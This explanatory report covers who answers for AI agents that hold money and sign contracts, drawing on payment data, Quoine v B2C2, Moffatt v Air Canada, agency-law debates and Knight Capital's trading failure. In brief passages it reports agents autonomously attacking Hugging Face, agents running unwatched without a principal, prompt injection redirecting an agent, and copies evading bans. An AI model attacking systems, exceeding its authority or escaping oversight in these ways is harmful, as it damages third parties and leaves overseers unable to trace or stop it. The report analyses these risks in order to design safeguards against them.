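# Identity, spending limits and jurisdiction for AI agents that hold money and sign contracts

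## What changes when software holds money and makes agreements

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act toward a goal without a person approving each step. Since 2025, payment companies have been opening their systems to such agents, which now order coffee, book rides and hotel rooms, and buy data or computing time from other software. The industry calls this agentic commerce. Buying anything involves both paying and agreeing to terms, and an agent does both for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The other party to the deal, usually a seller, is the counterparty.

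When a purchase goes wrong, someone has to find out what happened, keep the loss from growing and get the money back. The usual ways of doing this developed around people and companies. Lawyers, payment firms and AI researchers have proposed adapting them by giving agents a lasting identity, limiting how much and how fast they can spend, and making their actions subject to a particular law and court.

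### One purchase, from instruction to payment

In February 2026 an AI agent bought cinema tickets in New Zealand, which Mastercard (2026) announced as the country's first fully authenticated agentic transaction on its network. The agent ran on Matilda, a large language model built by Maincode. It paid Event Cinemas with a Westpac debit card, and a payments company called IPSI processed the sale. Mastercard made the purchase itself as a demonstration, but any such purchase would involve the same kinds of parties.

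The user is the person who gives the instruction and whose money is at stake. The deployer is the firm that turns a general-purpose model into a working agent and offers it to users. Mastercard's New Zealand announcement mentions no separate deployer, but a later purchase in Hong Kong had one. Mastercard says an agent that the company CardInfoLink operates booked a ride to the airport through hoppa, a transport provider. The model developer (Maincode, in the cinema case) trains the underlying model and may know nothing about the purchase. "Payment provider" covers several firms, here the bank that issued the card, the card network and the processor. The counterparty was Event Cinemas.

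One corporate group can hold several of these roles. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs the Qwen app. Users order food and drinks by chatting with the app, and the orders go to Taobao Instant Commerce, another Alibaba business.

In outline, the user tells the agent what to buy, and the agent searches for a suitable offer. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard completes live agentic transaction in Hong Kong with HSBC and DBS*, Mastercard's system records the user's consent before the transaction and assigns each agent its own token, a code that identifies the agent to the payment system. The user confirms with a passkey, a cryptographic login usually stored on a phone and unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan. The seller's processor then sends the request through the card network to the bank, which approves or refuses it. In the New Zealand purchase, the bank, the processor's side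 and the cinema could all see that an agent was buying.

So a person keeps the card and is still close to the decision. People are less involved in the other kind of agent payment, which Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* calls micro commerce: small, frequent payments from one piece of software to another, usually for well under a dollar. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes a developer giving an agent an allowance by putting stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency, typically the dollar) into its wallet, the software that holds the keys needed to move digital money. The agent then pays for services as it works, without asking anyone for approval.

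Many of these payments use x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the steps. The agent requests something, such as a page of market data. The seller's server replies with a price and the standard web code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) and pays the transaction fee. No person reviews the payment after the agent signs and before the money is transferred.

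### How much agents transact

Card payments by AI agents are a small business so far. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that for the coming year agentic commerce "all remains very small in the big scheme" of the company's business. The article also gives an estimate, which Mastercard cited in July, that agents handle 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If the estimate is right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase.

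China may be further along, though the numbers come from Alipay, which sells the service. In February 2026 it announced that its AI payment product had handled more than 120 million transactions in one week. By late May the total since launch was 300 million, according to FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure*. That one week accounts for about two fifths of the total, so it looks like a peak rather than normal use.

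The figures for x402 payments are public, but researchers disagree sharply about what they mean. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón writes that more than 87% were for less than ten cents. So many small payments look like machines buying from machines.

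*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced the sources and destinations of 136.7 million x402 payments made on the same blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. In 21.2% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group of wallets. Another 63.8% passed between wallets with a link to each other, such as a common source of funds. Those need not be fraudulent, since a platform may be moving money among its own accounts, but they don't show a customer buying from an independent seller. That left 15% of payments. The researchers put independent trade at no more than $20.3 million, and they could trace just $187,861 to a service they could name. Faking volume is cheap because facilitators cover the fees, and the researchers estimate that someone could reproduce the entire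 count for about $355,583 in fees.

Even a real sale need not involve an AI, because an ordinary script can follow the x402 sequence and leave an identical record. Hodge, who works for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Of that, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over some sixteen months. Hodge allows that his test may miss agents that pay one service the same price again and again, as a script would. Still, the range is a long way below the headline totals. And the trend is not simply upward: Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reports that x402 volume fell 93% in 2026. (A cumulative count can only rise, so this is compatible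 with the Chainalysis total.)

The difficulty these researchers had in counting agents also affects accountability. The blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment, so an outsider with the complete public record of a purchase may be unable to tell whether an agent made it, let alone whose agent it was.

### The legal terms

A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Westpac and the customer who holds its card are legal persons, but the agent is not. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity systems for agents, that an agent has no legal personhood and that a human or organisational principal delegates to it whatever identity it has. The money in an agent's wallet therefore belongs to somebody else, and any claim over what the agent did has to be made against somebody else.

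In law, an agent is someone whose authorised acts bind another party, the principal. A shop, for example, has to pay for what its buyer orders, but a buyer who exceeds his instructions may be personally liable. It is easier to treat software's authorised acts as binding on a principal than to hold the software itself liable for exceeding its instructions.

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. If an agent books cinema tickets for the wrong night, whether the user must pay depends on contract law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation without a contract, such as carelessly causing damage. If an agent sends so many requests to a stranger's website that the site goes down, the stranger has no agreement to rely on and would have to sue in tort.

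Under limited liability, a company's owners do not normally pay its debts from their own assets. Suppose the stranger wins a $50,000 lawsuit against the agent's deployer, a company with $500 in the bank. The stranger will normally collect only $500, even if the owners are rich.

Otsuka and colleagues say that no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They note that the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds the authority its principal delegated to it. However, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop on infrastructure for agents, point out that courts can already use tort law, property law and the legal personhood of companies to hold people accountable for what their agents do. All of these require a person or company that can be held accountable.

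### What ordinary accountability takes for granted

A buyer who is owed $2,000 by a seller who won't pay needs a name to put on the claim and an address to send it to. If the buyer wins and the seller still refuses, officers can seize the seller's bank balance or van. In criminal cases, a court can send someone to prison, which is possible only if they have a physical body. The threat of these measures has much of its effect before anyone sues, because a seller who expects to be trading next year under the same name and with the same van has a reason to pay now.

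Online businesses rely on sign-up steps that link an account to a person, usually without thinking about it. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025), written by two people at the startup Fewsats, follows an imaginary entrepreneur registering a web address. He has to supply an email address, a password, contact details and a credit card, then type in a code from his phone. The paper presents these steps as obstacles to agents, but they also leave a trail to a person. An agent that gets through them on its user's login is recorded only as that user. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys, which makes several agents appear in the log as one customer.

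Giving each agent its own key would help with the log, but it would not settle what counts as "the agent", since the term could refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues separate these into levels. In the cinema purchase, one level is the model, Matilda, which could be running in many other products at the same moment. Another is the configured agent, which is the model with its instructions, tools and access to a card. A third is the process running on a particular server when the tickets were bought, and thousands of such processes may share one configuration. The last is the permission that the cardholder gave. A person has one body to which all such things attach, but in software each level can change while the others stay the same. For example, an attacker who slips new instructions into the agent's input can redirect it without changing the model.

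Copying makes this worse. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino note that an operator can reproduce an agent exactly, including its knowledge and strategies, and can start or end copies instantly. If a marketplace bans an agent for cheating, the operator can open a new account and start a copy with the same habits and a clean record. If a thousand copies are running and one overpays by $10,000, stopping that one leaves 999 that would have done the same.

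If an operator merges an agent that has a good record with one that has a bad record, it is unclear which record the merged agent should carry. Moving an agent to a server in another country can take minutes, after which its old address no longer leads to it. Deleting an agent may erase its memory of why it acted, but does not reverse its transfers. A fine or ban cannot affect a deleted agent, and it is doubtful that the threat of one would have deterred it.

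Much of this matters less when there is a solvent company behind the agent, as there often is. Hadfield and colleagues mention a recent cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, which is easy to identify and locate and has a great deal of money. They worry about cases where the trail would not lead to such a company, either because a malicious deployer has hidden their involvement or because the agent no longer has a human principal and runs on servers that nobody watches closely.

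### Three tools and the question each one answers

An agent identifier is a lasting, checkable label that links an agent's acts to a record of what the agent is and who is responsible for it. The identity in question may be that of the human or organisation behind the act (thin identity) or that of the AI actor itself, as a lasting unit with stable goals (thick identity). In both cases, the label has to keep working when agents are copied or merged. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can trace an agent's ancestry and that works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

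Economic throttling limits how much harm an agent can do. The term covers any imposed limit on how much an agent can spend, hold or risk, or on how fast it can transact. A spending cap sets the maximum per purchase or per period, and a rate limit sets the maximum number or value of transactions per unit of time. Software can transact so quickly that a per-purchase cap alone may not prevent large losses. An agent with a cap of $50 per purchase and no other limit can lose $5,000 a minute, or $300,000 an hour, if it makes a hundred purchases a minute. Hodge finds a similar problem with x402 payments, which are too small to trigger controls on value and too numerous for controls on count, because those controls were designed for human customers. A payment mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, can include such limits. A capital requirement makes an entity keep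 a minimum of its own assets available to meet claims, so that a stranger who wins a $50,000 judgment against it can collect more than $500.

Spending limits of this kind work even if nobody ever learns who ran the agent, but they don't recover money the agent has already spent within them.

Jurisdiction concerns which court can act, and it has two parts that are easy to confuse. Governing law is the legal system whose rules decide the dispute, while personal jurisdiction is a court's power to bind a particular party. For example, a user in Auckland might have an agent, running on a server in Virginia, that buys a machine part from a seller in Munich. If the parties agreed that German law governs the sale, a New Zealand court might apply German rules, but it would have to decide separately whether it can bind the Munich seller. The server's location may have little to do with either question,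 particularly if the deployer moved the agent there that morning. Regulations also differ between countries. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the European Union's transparency rules may still break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content.

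## Quoine v B2C2: who is bound by a contract that software made

Identity, spending limits and jurisdiction help to reach the person who answers for an agent's deal. They are useful for this only if somebody is bound by the deal even when no person saw its terms. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether anyone was bound by 13 cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs had made overnight at about 250 times the market price. The judges knew of no earlier case in which anyone had pleaded mistake against a contract made by algorithms.

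### Two programs and a fallback price

Quoine ran a trading platform in Singapore and was its main market maker, meaning it kept posting offers to buy and sell so that other users always had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program read prices on other exchanges and posted orders to match. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company made around 98% of the platform's market-making trades.

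B2C2, an English company, also traded there as a market maker. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software. The software calculated its own prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. The program would fail if the platform had too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price, the "deep price". For sales of ether, this was 10 bitcoin per ether, when ether was trading at around 0.04 bitcoin. He had first set it at "a very high number", then cut it to 50 and finally to 10.

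On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program stopped receiving outside prices and stopped posting orders. It raised no alarm because the alarm setting was off. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the orders that remained.

Two users, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April the platform calculated from its nearly empty order book that their collateral no longer covered their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the usual rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the platform had no check to stop it from selling 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

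At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine's support team with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account, and B2C2 sued.

### What the majority decided

The court first held that contracts existed between B2C2 and the two borrowers, and that Quoine only provided the venue. It did not matter that no person knew of the trades when they happened. The judges relied on an English case about software that issued insurance policies using criteria the insurers had set in advance. The insurers had to honour those policies, including any they hadn't yet heard of. Similarly, the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by setting it up to take money.

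Quoine's own terms counted against it because they described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which mentioned a power to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". But Quoine had never told users that the statement changed their contract, and the court held that the statement hadn't changed it.

Quoine's main defence was mistake, which takes two forms in Singapore law. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, allows a court to set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both forms require a court to consider the other party's state of mind, but nobody at B2C2 was thinking about these trades when its software made them at midnight.

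The majority looked instead to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace the price to the person who had chosen it. Under their test, the trades would be open to challenge if Boonen wrote the fallback when he knew, or a reasonable person in his position would have known ("constructive knowledge"), that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and he meant to take advantage of the mistake. The test covered the period from the programming to the moment of contract, so it also applies to someone who discovers a problem after writing the program and leaves it running to profit from it.

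Quoine lost on two grounds. First, the borrowers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, but they had made no mistake about a term, because the platform bought at the best available price, as instructed. Second, Boonen lacked the necessary knowledge. The trial judge had accepted that he included the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in freak conditions, without thinking in any detail about how someone might come to accept it. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister. The morning email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades.

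The court voted four to one to uphold the ruling that Quoine had broken its contract. It reversed a separate finding that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had limited B2C2 to damages because bitcoin's price had risen so much by the trial that making Quoine hand over the coins seemed too harsh.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority had examined the wrong moment. On their approach, Boonen would have had to know, long before the trades, that every possible sale at his fallback price would result from an error, which almost nobody could know. Mance, who wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords," would have considered what any reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened overnight. The only explanation was a major breakdown, as Boonen's email had shown within hours.

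He wanted to use equity rather than the common law because a court of equity can refuse to undo a deal once an innocent third party has relied on it. That could have happened here, because B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, though nobody argued that these sales should block a reversal.

The majority replied that both sides had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a final chance to check the price, and that a judge shouldn't supply one afterwards. This is reasonable for professional traders, who depend on finality and can read the exchange's rules. Quoine could also have written itself a proper power to cancel. Mance accepted that Quoine could have done this, but said that better drafting could nearly always have avoided a mistake, and the law gives relief for mistakes anyway.

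### When no programmer chose the terms

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". An agent built on a language model can cause the difficulty without having a mind, by agreeing to terms that no person wrote.

Suppose a user tells an agent to sell an old camera lens, worth $20, for as much as it can get. The buyer's agent mistakes the lens for a rare model and offers $5,000, and the seller's agent accepts. The price is 250 times the going rate, as in Quoine, but no programmer chose it in advance, as Boonen had. The model's developer never considered camera lenses, the deployer wrote general instructions about bargaining and payment, and the user named no price. If a court looks for a person who knew that only a mistaken buyer would pay $5,000, it will find nobody,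 and the sale will stand. The test therefore protects sellers who never thought about mistaken buyers, although it was meant to catch people who plan to exploit them.

The majority refers to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", which could cover a user who reads the negotiation and lets it continue. It could also cover a user who deliberately looks away, since Singapore law treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. However, most people use an agent so that they don't have to watch the negotiation.

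The agent's log might even record that the buyer seems to have confused two models. If a human shop assistant had noticed this, a court could normally treat the shop as knowing it. The majority's rule doesn't count information that exists only in the software. A Delaware draft law would address this with presumptions about an AI's knowledge and intent. Mance's test works better here because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer. Anyone who saw a price of $5,000 for a $20 lens would suspect an error, though the test would do little for a buyer who paid $45.

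### The present default

Disputes over mistake are unusual. More often, the parties disagree about whether the user has to honour what the agent agreed to, and under existing law the user usually does.

The main US text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, in the version the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing that the software will then complete the sale. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

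"Electronic agent" here just means a program. The drafters regarded it as a tool, and held that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw that programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adjust the definition if that happened. Section 14 therefore rules out the objection that no human saw the deal, but it has no rule for a deal that the human would never have made.

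The Model Law on Automated Contracting goes further. The United Nations commission on international trade law adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The law expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Under article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the lens example, the sale is attributed to the seller and the purchase to the buyer.

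Article 8, which countries may leave out, would then give the buyer a defence. A party cannot rely on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. That looks close to Mance's position. But a court would still have to decide what a party "knew" when only its software was present. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left it to judges. Any agreement between the parties also overrides the article, so Quoine's "irreversible" clause might have ruled out this defence.

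Businesses can settle some of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses drafted for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved them. A consumer whose agent shops at a hundred sites in an afternoon, however, will mostly be accepting the sites' own terms.

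The best-known ruling about a business and its chatbot involved much less money. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied in time, and was refused.

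In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

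Moffatt won in tort, because Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and not because the chatbot had made a binding promise of a refund. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. It is also a small step because the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the Canadian law firm Lerners notes, and because Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal therefore had no occasion to consider whether AI should make a difference. Its reasoning fits a company's own website well, but less so a user's agent that operates on other people's sites.

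### Instrument or agent

All these rules treat the software as a tool. Some lawyers would rather start from agency law, which already deals with assistants who use their own judgment. Deborah DeMott argues against this in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She was the lead drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of the subject. In a review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), Mik quotes her conclusion that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

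DeMott describes agency as a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes the principal loyalty, accepts the principal's control, and is liable for losses it causes. Software is not a person, cannot consent, and has nothing to pay with. She worries that people who borrow the vocabulary of agency law will forget the rules that give the words their meaning.

The choice affects who bears a loss. Suppose a user limits an agent to $300 for a flight and it books one for $900. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the user is normally bound by the booking, and the airline can insist on $900 unless a rule like article 8 applies. Under agency law, the user would be bound only if they had authorised the purchase or led the airline to believe that the agent had authority. Otherwise the airline would have to claim against the agent for exceeding its authority, and the agent owns nothing.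 Treating the software as a legal agent could therefore leave sellers worse off.

DeMott does see a use for parts of agency law. Apparent authority, the rule that protects an outsider who reasonably relies on how the principal has presented an agent, could help to hold a company liable when it puts software forward to deal with customers. Mik is doubtful, because a customer using a shopping bot on Amazon's site probably doesn't think of the bot and Amazon as two entities, and if the bot is only a tool, Amazon is liable without the doctrine.

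DeMott and Mik also differ over imputed knowledge, the rule by which a principal counts as knowing what the agent knows. The rule would solve the lens case, because the seller would count as knowing the line in the agent's log. DeMott thinks it could simplify litigation. Mik objects that the rule was made for human memory, and that "knowledge" in a neural network's weights is hard to extract. That objection is strong for whatever a model learned in training, but it seems weaker for a short written log of one sale.

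On the other side, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2024) uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to identify what can go wrong: the agent may know more than the user, have too much discretion, or serve someone else's interests. But it also warns that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly on software that is fast and hard to interpret. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more confident in agency law, arguing that nobody could design a complete framework from scratch and that agency law, updated step by step, is a better starting point.

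*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes a position between these. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid. For each harm, they look for a way to prevent it in software before trying to apply rules made for people.

Desai and Riedl base much of their argument on the application programming interface, or API, the channel through which one program sends requests to another. An agent ordering pizza through an API can only make requests that the pizzeria's server accepts. They discuss the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's worry that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. The server could refuse any order above twenty, or hold it until a person confirms. A human assistant who exceeds instructions faces a penalty afterwards, whereas a server can stop the order from going through. Desai and Riedl therefore consider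 such controls "arguably stronger" than legal discipline.

Developers train models to avoid harmful outputs, a practice called value alignment, but Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of an agent's legal duty of loyalty. A human travel agent who secretly takes a hotel's commission and steers clients there breaks that duty. Desai and Riedl want developers to make loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest part of alignment. They also propose that AI agents explain themselves after a mistake, and before acting so that the user can step in.

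Quoine partly supports them. A check on Pulsar's balance would have stopped the platform from selling 3,000 bitcoin for a user who had 13.5, but nobody had written one. Sellers also tend to design their servers to protect their own interests, and a pizzeria that is happy to sell a thousand pizzas has little reason to query the order. Software can do some of what agency law does, but the law still has to give someone a reason to build the controls and decide who bears the loss when they are missing.

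### Harm to people who agreed to nothing

When an agent harms a stranger, the claim is in tort, and the developer, the deployer and the user are all possible defendants. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes US law as unsettled on which of them is responsible. The firm expects courts to draw on agency law, product liability and the parties' own contracts.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, explains that the choice is hard because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao would divide cases by how the person and the software interacted. When someone uses the agent purely as a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings would still apply. Cases in which the user and the agent planned together, or the agent strayed on its own, would need separate treatment.

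The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model may be liable as the manufacturer, and the model's developer may be liable for a defective component.

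Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. As of 5 December 2026, the 1985 directive still applies. The new directive will be of limited help with agents that hold money, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. If an agent overpays by $10,000 and causes no other harm, the user will have to rely on contract law, negligence or some other national rule.

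Since 1 January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. The statute does not settle how a developer and a deployer should share the loss. The plaintiff still has to prove a case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. When an agent improvises, the parties are likely to fight over foreseeability.

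## Knight Capital: why automated traders have limits on speed and exposure

Contract and tort law decide who pays for a loss after it happens, but limits on how fast a program can trade and how much it can hold can keep the loss small. A rule on access to the exchanges has required US stockbrokers to have such limits since 2011. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trading. Old code that nobody had deleted caused the trading, and no AI was involved.

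### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. The order settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, originally used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The change did no harm while Power Peg was off, but if anything switched it on, the function would keep sending orders with nothing to stop it.

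In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old activation flag (a yes-or-no setting). A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

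When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but the router never received that information. While the router kept trading, staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too.

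When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

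### The checks that were missing

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. A broker must have controls that block any order that would take a customer's total or the firm's total over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with the wrong price or size.

Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million position limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the router kept trading until the unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit within the first second.

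Knight relied on people watching a screen to enforce its limits. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no alerts, and didn't display the limits, so they had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

Knight had other controls on orders before they reached the router, but these could not protect against a fault in the router itself. The SEC criticised the firm for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a check between the model's decision and the payment. A limit written into the model's instructions is in the wrong place, since the model itself may be malfunctioning.

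Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the 2012 failure, it called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

### How pre-trade limits, kill switches and circuit breakers work

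A pre-trade limit checks each order a program creates before it reaches the market. The check compares the order's price and size with permitted ranges. It then adds the order's value to what the account already holds and to any orders still waiting, and rejects the order if the total is too high. Knight's position limits did not count waiting orders. Suppose an account has a $1 million limit and holds $900,000 of shares. If the check counts only completed trades, the program can send ten $80,000 orders in quick succession and all of them will pass.

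*Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models trade on real prediction markets, uses limits of this kind. Each model has a separate $10,000 account and can put no more than 15% of the account's value into one market. Software checks that the account can cover each order, including fees, before sending it. The models cannot borrow or move money between accounts, so each can lose at most its $10,000.

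A kill switch stops a program from trading by blocking new orders and cancelling unfilled ones. It leaves existing holdings alone. European Union rules require algorithmic traders to have one, as Wang and Saxena note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). A firm can use it before anyone knows what is wrong. Knight's technicians tried to find the cause first, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

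Exchanges run circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone. US exchanges agreed to introduce market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that a pause lets brokers contact their clients and get new instructions or more collateral. Other breakers apply to single stocks. The US system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps a large stock's price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

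A market-wide circuit breaker would probably have done little to stop Knight's trading, because it responds to a fall in the whole market and Knight was buying 80 stocks while selling 74 others.

### A spending limit that allows for bursts

A strict hourly limit on an agent's spending would get in the way of an occasional large purchase. A common solution is to give the agent an allowance, *b*, that it can spend at once, and to refill the allowance at a steady rate, *r*, until it is full again. The agent can spend the most by using the whole allowance immediately and then spending each refill as it arrives:

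most that can be spent in time *t* = *b* + *rt*

With an allowance of *b* = $500 and a refill rate of *r* = $50 an hour, the agent can spend at most $500 + ($50 × 24) = $1,700 in a day and $8,900 in a week. The allowance sets the largest single purchase, while the refill rate accounts for more of the total as time passes. Because the maximum keeps growing, the limit mainly gives the user time to notice a problem.

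The calculation assumes one agent, but an operator can run many copies. A hundred copies with the same limit can spend $170,000 in a day, although each stays within its $1,700. Copies that run one after another can also exceed that amount. If an operator replaces the agent every hour and each replacement starts with a full allowance, together they can spend 24 × $550, or $13,200, in a day.

The solution is to attach the limit to something all the copies share. If they draw on one account with one allowance, they can spend a total of $1,700 a day, however many there are. Dividing the limit by a hundred would give the same total, but then no copy could buy anything over $5. The market access rule likewise counts a customer's orders together, whichever program sent them.

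One account is enough when a single bank or payment company sees every purchase. If the copies use different wallets and platforms, they also need a common identifier (a later section discusses one), or each platform will treat its copy as a new customer. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulation of marketplaces, studies fraud by one party using many identities. Agents that create other agents raise the same problem. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would base an agent's economic permissions on its robustness in tests, but it leaves open what to do when an agent maliciously creates sub-agents.

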